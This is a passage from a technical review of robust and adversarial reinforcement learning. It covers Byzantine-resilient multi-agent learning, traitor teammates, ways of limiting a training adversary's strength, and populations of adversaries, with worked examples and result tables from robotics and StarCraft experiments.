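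For example, three agents might report rewards of 0, 0 and 9. The average reward among the honest agents is 3 if all three are honest, but 0 if only the third is lying. The first two agents receive the same messages in both cases, so no calculation can give them the right answer in both.

The problem remains if the agents accept a weighted average instead. No algorithm can guarantee that more than |N| − f honest agents have a positive weight, where |N| is the number of honest agents and f is the number of Byzantine agents that the algorithm must tolerate. With eight honest agents and two Byzantine ones, two of the honest agents may have zero weight.

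This proof relies on private rewards. A cooperative team in which everyone sees the same reward has no private rewards to lie about, so the result does not transfer directly.

### Network conditions that restore exact learning

Exact learning becomes possible again if the agents are honest and the attacker can only corrupt messages between them. In *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026), each agent sends its estimate to its neighbours, which pass it on to their own neighbours. An agent accepts an estimate only if enough identical copies arrive by different routes.

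The network must have enough routes for this check to work. Two agents have one short route for each neighbour they share, plus one if they are directly linked. A network is (r, r′)-redundant if every pair of agents has either at least r short routes or at most r′, and if the pairs with at least r connect the whole network. The gap between r and r′ prevents an attacker from making agent A accept agent B's estimates while B rejects A's. Such one-sided exchanges would bias the result.

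In the Q-learning version, the attacker can corrupt F links in each of the two rounds of messages. In the first round, it can give false values to 2F agents, because each link carries messages both ways. In the second, it can add F more false copies. An agent may receive 3F false copies, so it needs 3F + 1 matching ones. The attacker can also spoil up to 3F of the true copies, so there must be 6F + 1 routes.

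*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) extends the method to actor-critic learning. Here the attacker can corrupt only F messages in total at each time step, so the network needs fewer routes.

| | Q-learning | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|
| **Network condition** | (6F + 1, 0)-redundant | (r, r − 2F − 1)-redundant, with r > 2F |
| **Matching copies needed** | 3F + 1 | r − F |
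| **Links for ten agents when F = 1** | 42 of a possible 45 | 24 of a possible 45 |
| **What learning converges to** | The optimal values | The same kind of limit as without an attack |

The link counts follow from Lee and Panagou's construction, in which r hub agents are linked to everyone. Their condition is demanding, but a computer can check it in time that grows with the cube of the number of agents. Many earlier methods need a different condition, (2F + 1)-robustness, for which no efficient general test is known.

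The actor-critic theorem covers only value and reward estimates that are linear in their parameters. Even then, the algorithm may converge to a policy that isn't the best one, which is also true of ordinary actor-critic learning.

In the Q-learning simulation, ten robots had to choose the best pair for each of six tasks while an attacker corrupted one link per round. Lee and Panagou's method found the best pair for all six tasks, while an earlier resilient method found it for only two. In the actor-critic test, ten agents learned to form a circle. Lee and Panagou's method reached the same reward as training without an attack, with either one or two corrupted messages per step. Two earlier defences ended with lower rewards. The agents in this test used neural networks, which the theorem does not cover.

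Neither guarantee covers a compromised teammate, because both proofs assume that every agent follows the procedure. Such a teammate could send the same false estimate to all its neighbours, and the check would accept it because every copy would match. Earlier methods that allow dishonest agents usually discard extreme values before averaging, but they guarantee only that learning ends near the right answer.

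### A traitor that holds back while the team learns

A traitor can prevent a team from learning to protect itself even if every reward is public and nobody sends messages. In Sun and Wang's model, the team has to improve its policy over K episodes while hidden traitors overwrite their part of the team's plans.

Sun and Wang judge the team by its security regret. In each episode, this is the difference between the best possible worst-case return and the worst-case return of the policy the team used. They show that the total splits exactly into two parts:

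security regret = return regret + response gap

Return regret compares the best possible worst-case return with the average return the team's policy earns against the traitor's actual behaviour. The response gap measures how much further the traitor could have lowered that average return. The team can't observe the gap, because it never sees the attacks the traitor didn't make.

Suppose a courier chooses the left or right corridor, and its teammate is a known traitor. In building A the traitor can block only the left corridor, and in building B only the right. The traitor never blocks anything during learning, so the courier always gets through and earns a reward of 1, and its experience is the same in both buildings.

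If the courier goes left in 600 of 1,000 episodes, it is vulnerable 600 times if it is in building A and 400 times if it is in building B. The two numbers always add up to 1,000, so in at least one building the courier is vulnerable in half the episodes or more. Its return regret is zero in both buildings. Sun and Wang prove more generally that, for any learning algorithm, there are two such games, and the expected security regret is at least K/2 in at least one of them, even if the learner knows who the traitor is.

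If the traitor always attacks as hard as it can, the response gap is zero and learning becomes possible. Sun and Wang give an algorithm whose expected security regret is at most roughly

H² · S · √(A · K)

plus the expected response gap. Here H is the number of steps per episode, S the number of states and A the number of joint actions. Without a response gap, the bound on the average loss per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples. The algorithm never tries to identify the traitor. It learns which plans hold up under attack, so a team can become secure without solving the problem of whom to trust.

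The guarantee is for a centrally controlled team. It relies on a planning step in every episode, and Sun and Wang do not show how to carry out that step in polynomial time.

The result favours RARL's approach for a team that can train in a simulator. A simulated adversary that learns to cause as much harm as it can reveals weaknesses that a real traitor can hide by behaving well. This is an inference from the theorem, and it holds only for sabotage that the simulator can reproduce.

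## How strong the adversary should be

A simulated adversary that attacks as hard as it can reveals a protagonist's weaknesses, but it can also stop the protagonist from learning. If the adversary knocks a walking robot over at the start of every trial, the robot spends its training on the ground, where almost every action earns the same low reward. When Wu and colleagues sampled 50,000 training steps from a simulated walker, many of the samples under standard adversarial training showed a low torso, a tilted body and almost no forward speed.

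The problem is worst for systems that are hard to stabilise. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) argues that a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller in these systems. One well-timed push can topple a pole, whereas the controller has to respond well at every step to keep it upright.

RARL caps the adversary's force, but the same cap has to suit every state and every stage of training. Newer methods restrain the adversary in other ways.

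### A stability constraint and a cost ratio

Zhai and colleagues constrain both players during training with a dissipation inequality, an idea from H∞ control. In its standard form, it uses a function V(s) ≥ 0 that behaves like stored energy, and it requires at every step that

V(s′) − V(s) ≤ β²w² − z²

As before, w is the disturbance, z is the error to keep small and β limits the amplification. If we add up the inequality over a whole run, every V cancels except the first and the last, so the total of z² is at most β² times the total of w², plus V at the start. Enforcing the inequality at every step therefore enforces the H∞ limit on the whole run.

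In simulated robots and a flight simulator, this made controllers more robust to changed conditions and able to cope with stronger adversaries. A policy trained in simulation also flew a real quadcopter, where it outperformed a standard feedback controller. *Taming the Adversary* objects that such constraints need extra tuning and computation, and proposes a simpler change, in which the adversary maximises a ratio:

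J₁ / J₂ = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] / E[|w₀|² + γ|w₁|² + γ²|w₂|² + …]

Here c is the protagonist's cost at each step. If the adversary doubles its force, J₂ quadruples. The ratio then falls by a quarter if the cost triples and rises by a quarter if the cost grows fivefold, so doubling the force raises the ratio only if the cost more than quadruples. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' penalty Rw, the ratio doesn't require the designer to choose a weight.

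The training algorithm works with the logarithm of the ratio, so the adversary follows the gradient

∇J₁ / J₁ − ∇J₂ / J₂

The protagonist follows −∇J₁ / J₁, which points in the same direction as its gradient without the ratio, so the method affects the protagonist only by changing the adversary it trains against. The ratio resembles an H∞ norm but lacks that norm's worst-case guarantee, because it measures the damage from one learned adversary rather than the worst possible one.

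If the task has a nonzero cost even without a disturbance, the ratio also grows without limit as the disturbance shrinks to zero. An adversary that maximised it exactly might therefore barely push. The algorithm weakens this incentive by adding 1 to each denominator in the gradient.

The main test was a cart balancing two poles, one on top of the other, in which a fall ends the trial with a penalty. The researchers removed the learned adversary and applied a constant sideways force. These are mean costs over 20 seeds, where lower is better:

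| Force | Ratio method | Best of the other six methods |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.08 | 0.91 (random pushes) |
| **2** | 0.62 | 2.54 (random pushes) |
| **4** | 2.63 | 5.13 (RARL) |
| **6** | 7.29 | 8.01 (RARL) |

At a force of 4, the poles fell in 8% of trials with the ratio method, compared with at least 54% for five of the other methods. The ratio method also had the lowest cost for eight of nine combinations of pole masses. The exception was a heavy upper pole on a light lower one, where its cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for Tessler and colleagues' probabilistic method.

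The random pushes help show whether the adversary needs to learn at all, which the original RARL experiments left open. On the double pendulum, random pushes beat RARL at forces up to 2 and for eight of the nine mass combinations. RARL was better only under the strongest forces. So an unrestrained learned adversary can be less useful than random pushes, although the restrained one beat both in most conditions.

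On a single pendulum, where a fall does not end the trial, the ratio method had no clear advantage. At a force of 6, its cost was 34.1, compared with 28.5 for RARL. For the worst combination of masses, its cost was 16.7, compared with 21.9 for RARL and 11.8 for a policy trained on varied masses. Training with random pushes gave the worst result on that measure, 39.2, but this may be because the pushes were too strong. About 40% of them would have exceeded the learned adversary's maximum force.

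### Attacks that leave the task achievable

A single limit on the size of attacks doesn't account for where they happen. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. An agent can recover from a strong disturbance on open ground, but the same disturbance on the bridge may make crossing impossible. If there is no other route, the agent learns nothing useful.

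They therefore limit what an attack may cost the agent. For a given state and action, let N be the best achievable return with no attack and W the best achievable return under the worst permitted attack. An attack is α-reward-preserving if an agent that adapts to it can still obtain at least

W + α(N − W)

With N = 100, W = 20 and α = 0.6, the attack must leave a return of at least 68 within reach.

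α also determines how much weight the agent gives to safety. Suppose a risky path has N = 10 and W = 0, and a safe one has N = 8 and W = 6. If the attacks reduce each path's value to its limit, then at α = 0.6 the risky path is worth 6 and the safe one 7.2, so the agent takes the safe one. Above α = 0.75, it takes the risky one. In a small grid world, planning for the worst attack kept the agent from reaching its goal, while α = 0.3 let the agent reach it.

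For neural networks, Schott and colleagues train a critic to predict the return for each size of attack. At every step, the method tries 40 sizes and finds the largest that still lets the agent earn enough reward. It then draws the actual size at random, with a small chance of exceeding that limit.

The method was tested on HalfCheetah with an adversary that distorts the agent's observations. Agents trained against attacks of one fixed size coped with that size but did much worse against smaller or larger ones. Training with random sizes gave broader robustness. The adaptive method with α = 0.6 did better than both at every attack size tested and with no attack. These results come from only one robot and three seeds.

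### Weakening the adversary near a fall

RACER changes the adversary's reward. If the protagonist receives rₚ, the adversary receives

−(rₚ + R(s))

where R(s) measures how close the robot is to losing control. For the simulated walker, one part of R(s) is a weight times max(0, 1.2 − h), where h is the height of the torso. With a weight of 2, a torso at 0.9 costs the adversary 0.6 per step, so it has less reason to keep pushing a robot that is already collapsing. The designer sets the thresholds for each robot, and training adjusts the weights.

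Wu and colleagues compared three versions on the walker. Weakening the attack in risky states gave higher returns and less variation than ignoring risk. Strengthening the attack in risky states destabilised training.

RACER also changes the critics. Soft actor-critic trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimation. Attacks make the critics disagree, so the lower estimate can become much too low. RACER adds a penalty proportional to the squared difference between the two estimates, divided by their typical size.

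Removing either the risk term or the critic penalty lowered performance, and removing both lowered it most. The risk term mainly sped up early learning, while the penalty made training steadier. The evidence for the penalty alone is less convincing. With a weight of 0.0001, the walker's mean score rose from 214 to 264 and the hopper's from 93 to 132. With 0.001, all four tasks scored below training without the penalty, and with 0.01 all four scored above it. With five seeds, this pattern may be mostly noise.

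RACER still needs a cap on the adversary's force. Wu and colleagues set the maximum force at 1 for the walking robots but only 0.005 for the cart and pole, to keep the adversary from overwhelming sensitive systems.

### A driving game that was not zero-sum

Giving the adversary a second goal is an older idea. Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated car to keep or change lanes on an empty road. The adversary could alter acceleration and steering by up to 20% of their maximum. In a strictly zero-sum game, they saw three kinds of failure:

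- The car drove too cautiously.
- It never recovered from failures early in training.
- The adversary always used its maximum disturbance, so the car learned to handle only that.

The adversary then received a bonus of 3 for each of the two controls that it disturbed by less than the maximum. The bonus was meant to produce weak disturbances at first and stronger ones as the car improved.

The published rewards suggest that the bonus did more than that. The car earns at most 3.5 per step, so an adversary that collects both bonuses gains at least 2.5 for every step the car stays on the road. The adversary gets 5 once for driving the car off the road, plus any bonuses for that step, and the trial ends. Unless it discounts future rewards heavily, the adversary usually does better by letting the car drive on, so its incentives partly match the car's.

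Against a newly trained adversary, RARL's ordinary zero-sum policy earned about as much as a policy trained without an adversary. The policies from the games with a bonus left the road less often. The best result came from combining the bonus with fictitious self-play, in which each player trains against the average of its opponent's past behaviour. That policy never left the road in this test or in one with random disturbances concentrated near the maximum.

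When Ma and colleagues changed the car's steering response or the distance between its axles, most of the adversarially trained policies were both less safe and less efficient than the ordinary one. Only the policy trained with both the bonus and fictitious self-play was safer, and it earned slightly less reward. The researchers trained one network per method, so some of the differences could be luck.

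With both RACER and the driving bonus, the game is no longer zero-sum, so Shapley's theorem doesn't apply and the protagonist's return against its training adversary is no longer an estimate of its worst-case return. A designer who trains with a restrained adversary therefore needs to test against an unrestrained one, as Wu and colleagues and Ma and colleagues did.

### A teammate has no force limit

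A designer can weaken an adversary that applies forces by reducing their size, but this doesn't work for discrete choices, such as a teammate's decision to open the wrong door. A compromised teammate can also take every action that a loyal one can. The natural ways to set the adversary's strength are therefore to choose how many team members it controls, how often it acts and when.

Frequency alone says little about the harm. Suppose a task lasts 20 steps and the adversary replaces two of a teammate's actions on average. The team's chance of success depends on the task and on who chooses the moments:

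| | Every step must go right | Only the last step matters |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance replaces each action with probability 0.1** | 12% | 90% |
| **The adversary picks two steps** | 0% | 0% |

Adding one more compromised team member can also be enough to make learning impossible. Suppose lifting a beam takes three robots from a team of four. If one robot is compromised, the other three can still learn to lift the beam. If two are compromised, the other two, like the walker that never gets off the ground, learn nothing because they get no reward whatever they do.

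Among the single-agent remedies, Schott and colleagues' rule transfers to teams more easily than the cost ratio or the dissipation inequality because it limits lost return. The other two need a size for each disturbance, and a teammate's choice of the wrong door has no size. A designer could count replaced actions instead, but the table shows that this count tracks harm poorly. Under Schott and colleagues' rule, if a team can earn 10 when everyone is loyal and 4 with a fully hostile teammate, α = 0.5 permits any attack that still lets the team earn 7. The designer could then adjust how often the adversary takes over until the team can just reach 7. This extension is untested, since Schott and colleagues leave multi-agent problems to future work.

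RACER's approach poses a risk for teams that it doesn't pose for robots, because a traitor can wait until the team is fragile, while a floor doesn't become slippery because a robot is about to fall. If a team's training adversary backs off in fragile situations, the team gets little practice where a real traitor would do the most damage.

A reasonable compromise is to restrain the adversary early in training and then increase its strength to the full level. This too is an inference, and the evidence from single robots is mixed. CAT, which adjusts the adversary's strength on a schedule, did worse than plain RARL in Wu and colleagues' tests.

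### Small shifts by every teammate

One method for several agents does have a strength setting. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, were concerned that agents adapt too closely to the partners they train with. In their method, M3DDPG, each agent learns as if all the others might act against it. Finding the worst joint action is intractable when actions are continuous, so M3DDPG moves each other agent's action a small step in the direction that most lowers the learner's estimated value:

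aⱼ′ = aⱼ − κ · ∂Qᵢ/∂aⱼ

Here Qᵢ is learner i's value estimate, aⱼ is the action of another agent j, and κ sets the size of the step. In four environments that mixed cooperation and competition, M3DDPG clearly outperformed existing methods.

One criticism is that this makes agents too cautious, because a real team rarely has a traitor in every position. Suppose ten robots carry a load that stays level if at least eight hold it at the agreed height. One traitor who lets go does no harm. But M3DDPG trains each robot for the case where all nine of its partners are slightly off, which would tip the load, so the robot may refuse to help carry it.

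The same assumption can also make agents rely too much on their teammates. If the load stays upright when every robot makes small errors, but overturns when one robot jerks violently, training with small shifts will not reveal the danger. M3DDPG therefore protects better against small errors by all teammates than against a single saboteur. This follows from how the method works, but the 2019 experiments do not test it.

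*ROMAX* (Sun, Kim and How, 2021) addresses a different weakness, that a single gradient step may miss the worst case. It replaces the neural networks in the inner problem with a simpler convex approximation and uses this to infer the other agents' worst-case policy updates. This improves the search for a worst case, but the learner still trains for partners who all work against it.

### How much harm one member can do

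The attack that cut a StarCraft team's win rate from 98.9% to 0% looks devastating, but a second experiment by Lin and colleagues shows how little skill such damage requires. They took direct control of one of the team's five soldiers and played 500 games with each of several strategies:

| What the controlled soldier does | Team's average reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Follows its trained policy** | 20.00 | 99.8% |
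| **Acts at random** | 11.10 | 3.4% |
| **Takes the action that its own network rates worst** | 10.52 | 1.0% |
| **Follows a learned attack policy** | 9.39 | 0% |

When one soldier acted at random, the team lost 84% as much reward as it did under the learned attack. Most of the harm therefore came from losing a competent soldier, and perhaps from having an erratic one nearby. Lin and colleagues do not report how the other four soldiers would do without the fifth, so we cannot tell how much of the damage any defence could have prevented.

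The learned attack involves some strategy. The soldier hides until its team is nearly beaten, then walks towards the enemy and gets itself killed. It sometimes lures teammates away. But once win rates are near zero, they barely differ between clumsy and clever attackers, so reward is the better measure of an attack's strength.

### When a weak attacker makes a team look strong

*CuDA2* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) took StarCraft teams that could beat an equal number of enemies almost every time and added one to three traitors, without removing any of the original fighters. The traitors cannot shoot their teammates, but they can bump into them and disrupt their formation.

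Traitors that simply received the negative of the team's reward learned badly. They tended to run away, probably because they found it hard to connect their own movements with rewards that depended on other soldiers' fighting. Chen, Liao and colleagues therefore added a bonus for pushing the loyal soldiers into unfamiliar positions. A neural network learns to recognise the usual positions, and its prediction error, Φ(s), measures how unusual the current ones are. At each step, the traitor receives an extra

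γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ is set to zero at the end of an episode, all these terms cancel except −Φ at the start. The traitor's actions therefore don't affect the total bonus, so the best attack is the same with or without it.

Traitors with the bonus still lowered the win rate further, especially when there were two or three of them. They collided with teammates early and then moved back and forth at the edge of their vision. Since the bonus cannot change which attack is best, the traitors without it had not found the best attack. Testing the team only with those traitors would have overestimated its robustness.

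The bonus may not lead to the best attack either. A designer can get a tighter estimate by training attackers in several ways and reporting the team's lowest score. Random and motionless traitors are useful baselines. If a learned attacker does no more damage than a random one, its training has probably failed.

### The price when nobody attacks

For linear systems, robustness generally costs something in normal conditions. One controller minimises the undisturbed cost, and *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* builds on a formula in which the extra cost of any other controller grows roughly with the square of its distance from that one. Applied to the earlier one-variable system, starting from x = 1, the arithmetic is:

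| Controller | K | H∞ norm | Undisturbed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best with no adversary** | −5.20 | 0.86 | 32.2 |
| **Equilibrium with the adversary** | −5.50 | 0.75 | 32.9 |
| **Lowest norm** | −6.00 | 0.63 | 37.0 |

The first improvement in robustness raises the cost only slightly. Moving to the equilibrium lowers the norm by 13% and raises the cost by 2%. Moving on to the lowest norm reduces it by a further 16% but adds 12% to the cost.

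The paper proves upper and lower bounds on this loss of performance under ordinary noise for larger systems. When the amplification β that the designer tolerates is large enough, both bounds shrink as 1/β⁴, so doubling β cuts them to about a sixteenth. The upper bound is larger when the controller has little influence over some part of the system, and the lower bound is larger when disturbances have a lot of influence. In a simulated Boeing 747, the robust controller performed almost as well under ordinary noise as the best standard controller.

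That law does not hold for neural networks, because ordinary training rarely finds the policy that performs best without disturbances. Adversarial training can therefore improve performance even when there are no disturbances, as it did on average for RARL's robots. The ratio method reduced the double pendulum's undisturbed cost to about a thirtieth of the cost under ordinary training, but roughly tripled the single pendulum's, from 0.61 to 1.91.

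For teams, the most direct evidence is that Li, Guo and colleagues' method performed as well as ordinary training when no attacker was present. In their matrix game, however, loyal partners are easy to recognise, so a team can limit its caution to when it is needed.

Robustness could reduce nominal performance much more when members cannot tell in time whether a teammate is loyal. In the earlier example with a single decisive step, relying on a loyal teammate earns 10 and acting alone earns 4. A team that always acts alone is safe from traitors but loses 60% of its nominal performance, compared with 2% in the linear example.

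The share of training episodes that contain a traitor is then another way to set the adversary's strength. In that example, a policy trained with a traitor in 50% of episodes still relies on its teammate, but one trained with a traitor in 70% acts alone. Li, Guo and colleagues used 50%, so a loyal member of a team of four starts each episode with a one-in-seven chance that any particular teammate is the traitor. If real compromises are much rarer, a designer could keep many episodes with a traitor but give those without one more weight when updating the policy. No experiment described here varies this share, so how much it lowers nominal performance remains unknown.

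## One adversary or many, and robustness to attacks not seen in training

RARL trains the protagonist against only one adversary, and however strong that adversary is, the protagonist may learn to beat it and no other. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) showed that this happens with simulated robots and that training against several adversaries helps.

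### Leaning into the wind

In their example, a robot learns to walk east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north at every step. When the wind stops, the robot keeps leaning and may fall over. A wind from the south would push it further in the direction it already leans.

Making the adversary random does not solve this if its policy is Gaussian, as is usual in robot control. Such a policy sets the mean and spread of a bell curve and draws the force at each step from it. A narrow curve centred on a north wind still produces a nearly steady north wind, while a wide curve centred on zero produces gusts from both sides that mostly cancel out. If a full-strength wind has force 1, a steady north wind delivers a total push of 100 over 100 steps, whereas independent gusts with a standard deviation of 1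 typically add up to about 10. No single bell curve can represent a strong, steady wind that might come from either side, so the robot never trains against one.

The limitation comes from the Gaussian policy, not the game. By Shapley's theorem, a finite zero-sum Markov game has an equilibrium with only one adversary, provided the adversary can assign any probability to each action. Vinitsky and colleagues leave open whether several adversaries would still help if a single one could observe a random signal, such as a coin toss before each trial to choose between north and south.

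### Sampling from a population

Their method, Robustness via Adversary Populations (RAP), works as follows:

1. Give the agent and each of n adversaries random starting parameters.
2. Before each trial, pick one adversary at random, with equal chances. It acts for the whole trial.
3. After a batch of trials, update the agent on all of them, and update each adversary only on the trials in which it acted.
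4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

The adversary can change each of the agent's actions, which range from −1 to 1, by up to 0.25 in either direction. The adversaries' rewards don't encourage them to differ, so the method relies on their different starting points and on chance during training. Overfitting to one adversary creates an opening for another. If the robot leans too far north to resist one adversary, for example, another that pushes from the south gains by pushing harder.

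To test for overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues took agents from several training runs and swapped their adversaries. Agents trained against one adversary scored well against their own but very badly against those from other runs. Agents trained against three scored about as well against new adversaries as against their own. This may be only because the adversaries in groups of three were weaker, so the tests on changed robots are more informative.

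Those tests used Hopper, HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant. The researchers chose each method's settings by its average score over a grid of masses and frictions. They then tested on eight new tasks in which different parts of the robot had unusually high or low friction. For comparison, they also trained policies with domain randomisation, drawing the masses and frictions from the same ranges as the grid. These are mean scores on the eight new tasks over ten seeds:

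| | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hopper** | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| **HalfCheetah** | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| **Ant** | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

The population's advantage over a single adversary is large on Hopper, moderate on HalfCheetah and negligible on Ant. On the original grid, training with one adversary scored slightly lower on Hopper than training with none (1,094 against 1,182), which conflicts with the RARL experiments. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that RARL did better in 2017 because its designers chose by hand where the adversary could push.

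Domain randomisation did best on two robots but failed on HalfCheetah, where friction ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 times its normal value. The policy became good at low friction but worse at higher friction. With a range of 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomisation was the most robust method. A population of adversaries is therefore most useful when the designer doesn't know which ranges to choose.

On Hopper, the test score rose as the number of adversaries increased to three, then roughly declined as it grew to eleven. The total experience was fixed, so with eleven adversaries, each learned from about a quarter as many trials as with three. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that undertrained adversaries caused the decline, but they did not test this separately.

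### A herd of adversaries

If every adversary trained perfectly, a population should make no difference. Each adversary would find the worst attack on the current agent, so averaging over them would give the worst case, and RAP's objective would be the same as RARL's. The benefit must therefore come from real adversaries getting stuck at different, imperfect attacks.

Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, make this argument precise for a related method. They prove that replacing one learning adversary with the most damaging of several leaves the solution unchanged, so using several helps only in finding that solution. They also calculate how many adversaries a random search needs. If a randomly drawn adversary has a 5% chance of being almost as damaging as the worst, then 59 independent draws include at least one such adversary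 with 95% probability.

Dong and colleagues also show a result for a fixed herd whose members all differ noticeably in their effects. If any adversary added to the herd would resemble an existing member, the herd's most damaging member is within ε of the true worst case. They say about 1/ε adversaries are needed, but their inequality gives only a minimum size for such a herd. Far more may be needed if adversaries can differ in many independent ways. For example, ten settings for each of five kinds of disturbance make 100,000 combinations.

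Their practical method, ROLAH, also addresses excessive caution. It trains the agent on its average return against the k most damaging adversaries in the herd, and only those k learn in that round. Suppose five adversaries leave the agent with returns of 20, 50, 80, 90 and 100:

| Adversaries that count | Value the agent tries to raise |
|---|---|
| **The worst one** | 20 |
| **The worst two** | 35 |
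| **All five, as in RAP** | 68 |

With k = 2, a single unusually damaging adversary cannot dominate training, and harmless adversaries do not weaken it. In MuJoCo tests, this approach produced more robust policies than RAP and the other methods Dong and colleagues tried.

### Varied attackers on a team

A team can overfit in the same way as the robot in the wind. In the earlier example, a courier gets through a building unless the guard parks in its corridor. If the only traitor in training always parks on the left, the courier learns to always go right, and a new traitor that parks on the right stops it every time. A team's attackers can also differ in which members they control, how many they control and when they attack.

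To isolate the effect of training against varied attackers, an experiment needs a baseline team trained against a single learned attacker. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) included one in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*. In their StarCraft battles, an attacker can override four to eight actions per battle, depending on the map. It chooses only which agent to attack and when, and that agent then takes the action with the lowest value according to its own value network.

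The ROMANCE method keeps an archive of attackers. In each round, it selects effective ones and trains them to lower the team's reward while differing from one another in which agents they attack and when. A new attacker joins the archive if it behaves differently enough from those already there. Otherwise, ROMANCE randomly keeps either the new attacker or the most similar old one. It alternates between training the selected attackers and training the team against them.

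Yuan and colleagues compared ROMANCE with versions of RARL and RAP adapted to the same attacks. Averaged over their six maps, the win rates in percent were:

| Training | No attack | Random attacks | New evolved attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No attacker** | 95 | 75 | 32 |
| **Random attacks** | 96 | 76 | 53 |
| **One learned attacker (RARL)** | 87 | 69 | 58 |
| **Plain population (RAP)** | 94 | 80 | 70 |
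| **ROMANCE** | 96 | 83 | 83 |

The evolved attackers in the last column came from separate runs of ROMANCE's own generator, which gives ROMANCE an advantage. The comparison between the team trained against one attacker and the team trained against a plain population is fairer, because neither had trained against that generator. The population-trained team did better on five of the six maps. The team trained against a single learned attacker also did worse than a team with no adversarial training when there was no attack or when attacks were random.

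The advantage of training against a population of attackers did not extend to heavier attacks. On one map, the teams had trained with eight overrides per battle. With six at test time, the population-trained team won 82% of battles and the team trained against one attacker won 73%. With twelve, both won 26%, and with fourteen, the population-trained team won 14% and the other team won 19%. Results varied widely between seeds, but training against attacks that varied in target and timing does not seem to have prepared the team for more frequent attacks.

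Random starting points also produced less variety than Vinitsky and colleagues had found sufficient for robots. When Yuan and colleagues mapped the behaviour of a plain population of attackers, most of the attackers clustered in a few areas. They varied the weight on diversity in ROMANCE on only one map, where setting it to zero or almost zero made the team less robust.

### Several members at once

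ROMANCE's attackers hit one team member at a time. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an attack that also targets the members who come to a victim's aid. It overrides one random soldier's actions for one step, then spends the next three steps overriding the soldiers whose value estimates changed most in response, since they are the most likely to heal or guard the victim. A neural network predicts how battles will unfold and picks moments when the attack will do the most damage.

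Their training method, WALL, exposes the team to this attack. The comparison again included RARL and RAP, on the same six maps but with different limits on the number of attacks, so the win rates do not match those of Yuan and colleagues:

| Training | No attack | Random attacks | Evolved attackers | Wolfpack attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No attacker** | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| **Random attacks** | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
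| **One learned attacker (RARL)** | 92.5 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 52.5 |
| **Plain population (RAP)** | 94.7 | 86.0 | 81.5 | 58.5 |
| **ROMANCE** | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| **WALL** | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

Teams trained against a population of attackers did better in every column than teams trained against a single attacker, though by only 2 to 8 points. But against the Wolfpack attack, a team trained with random attacks did better than those trained with one learned attacker, a population or ROMANCE. WALL also beat ROMANCE against evolved attackers, the kind ROMANCE had trained on. On these maps, then, the kind of attack used in training mattered more than the number of attackers.

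Variety within one kind of attack still helped. Lee, Hwang and colleagues tried starting each attack with the most damaging victim instead of a random one. Starting with a random victim generally produced more robust teams, although starting with the most damaging one could make the attack slightly more damaging. Teams also became less robust when the training attacks fell only on the most critical moments or were spread almost evenly over the battle.

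### A changing number of traitors

Both StarCraft studies override scattered actions, so every soldier is loyal most of the time. *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition* (Phan, Belzner and colleagues, 2021) studies members who are hostile for a whole episode, which is closer to a compromised teammate. In its method, RADAR, every member has a loyal policy and a hostile one. Training alternates between the loyal and hostile policies, with the share of hostile members drawn at random for each phase. Each side's critic adds up its members' individual values, because a sum works for any number of members.

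Phan and colleagues tested teams of four to sixteen agents on two tasks, hunting prey on a grid and moving jobs through a factory. The hostile members in the tests came from separate training runs and made up a quarter, half or three quarters of the team. The researchers scored each method by its worst result. RADAR was best in three of four settings and roughly level with ordinary cooperative methods in the smallest hunting task. It lost a little performance in most settings when the team worked with unfamiliar but cooperative partners.

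They also trained versions with a fixed share of hostile members. In the factory with four agents, on average, training with no hostile members beat training with half. With sixteen agents, the order reversed. RADAR came first or second in both without needing to know the right share in advance, which shows the value of varying the number of hostile members. Teams with only one loyal member improved fastest at first, then got worse as the hostile members learned to block that member.

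These comparisons do not show whether varied behaviour by the traitors helps, because each member had only one hostile policy at a time and none of the baselines trained against a single fixed group of traitors.

### When a team learns to recognise its attackers

Training against a population of adversaries may help teams less than it helps robots, because many teams remember past observations. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents had no memory, so they could not work out which adversary they faced and had to prepare for all of them.

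Suppose the courier makes ten trips per episode and sees where the guard parked after each one. In training, half the traitors always park on the left and half always park on the right. The courier can toss a coin on the first trip and then avoid the corridor where the guard last parked. It gets through 9.5 times on average, compared with 5 if it tossed a coin every time. But a new traitor that switches sides after every trip blocks all nine later trips, so the courier gets through only 0.5 times on average.

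The courier has learned to recognise the partners in its training population, but not to withstand traitors in general. Adversaries that keep learning would discover the switch if their policies also had memory, so a designer who trains a team with memory should give the attackers memory too. None of these studies tests this.

### From one kind of disturbance to another

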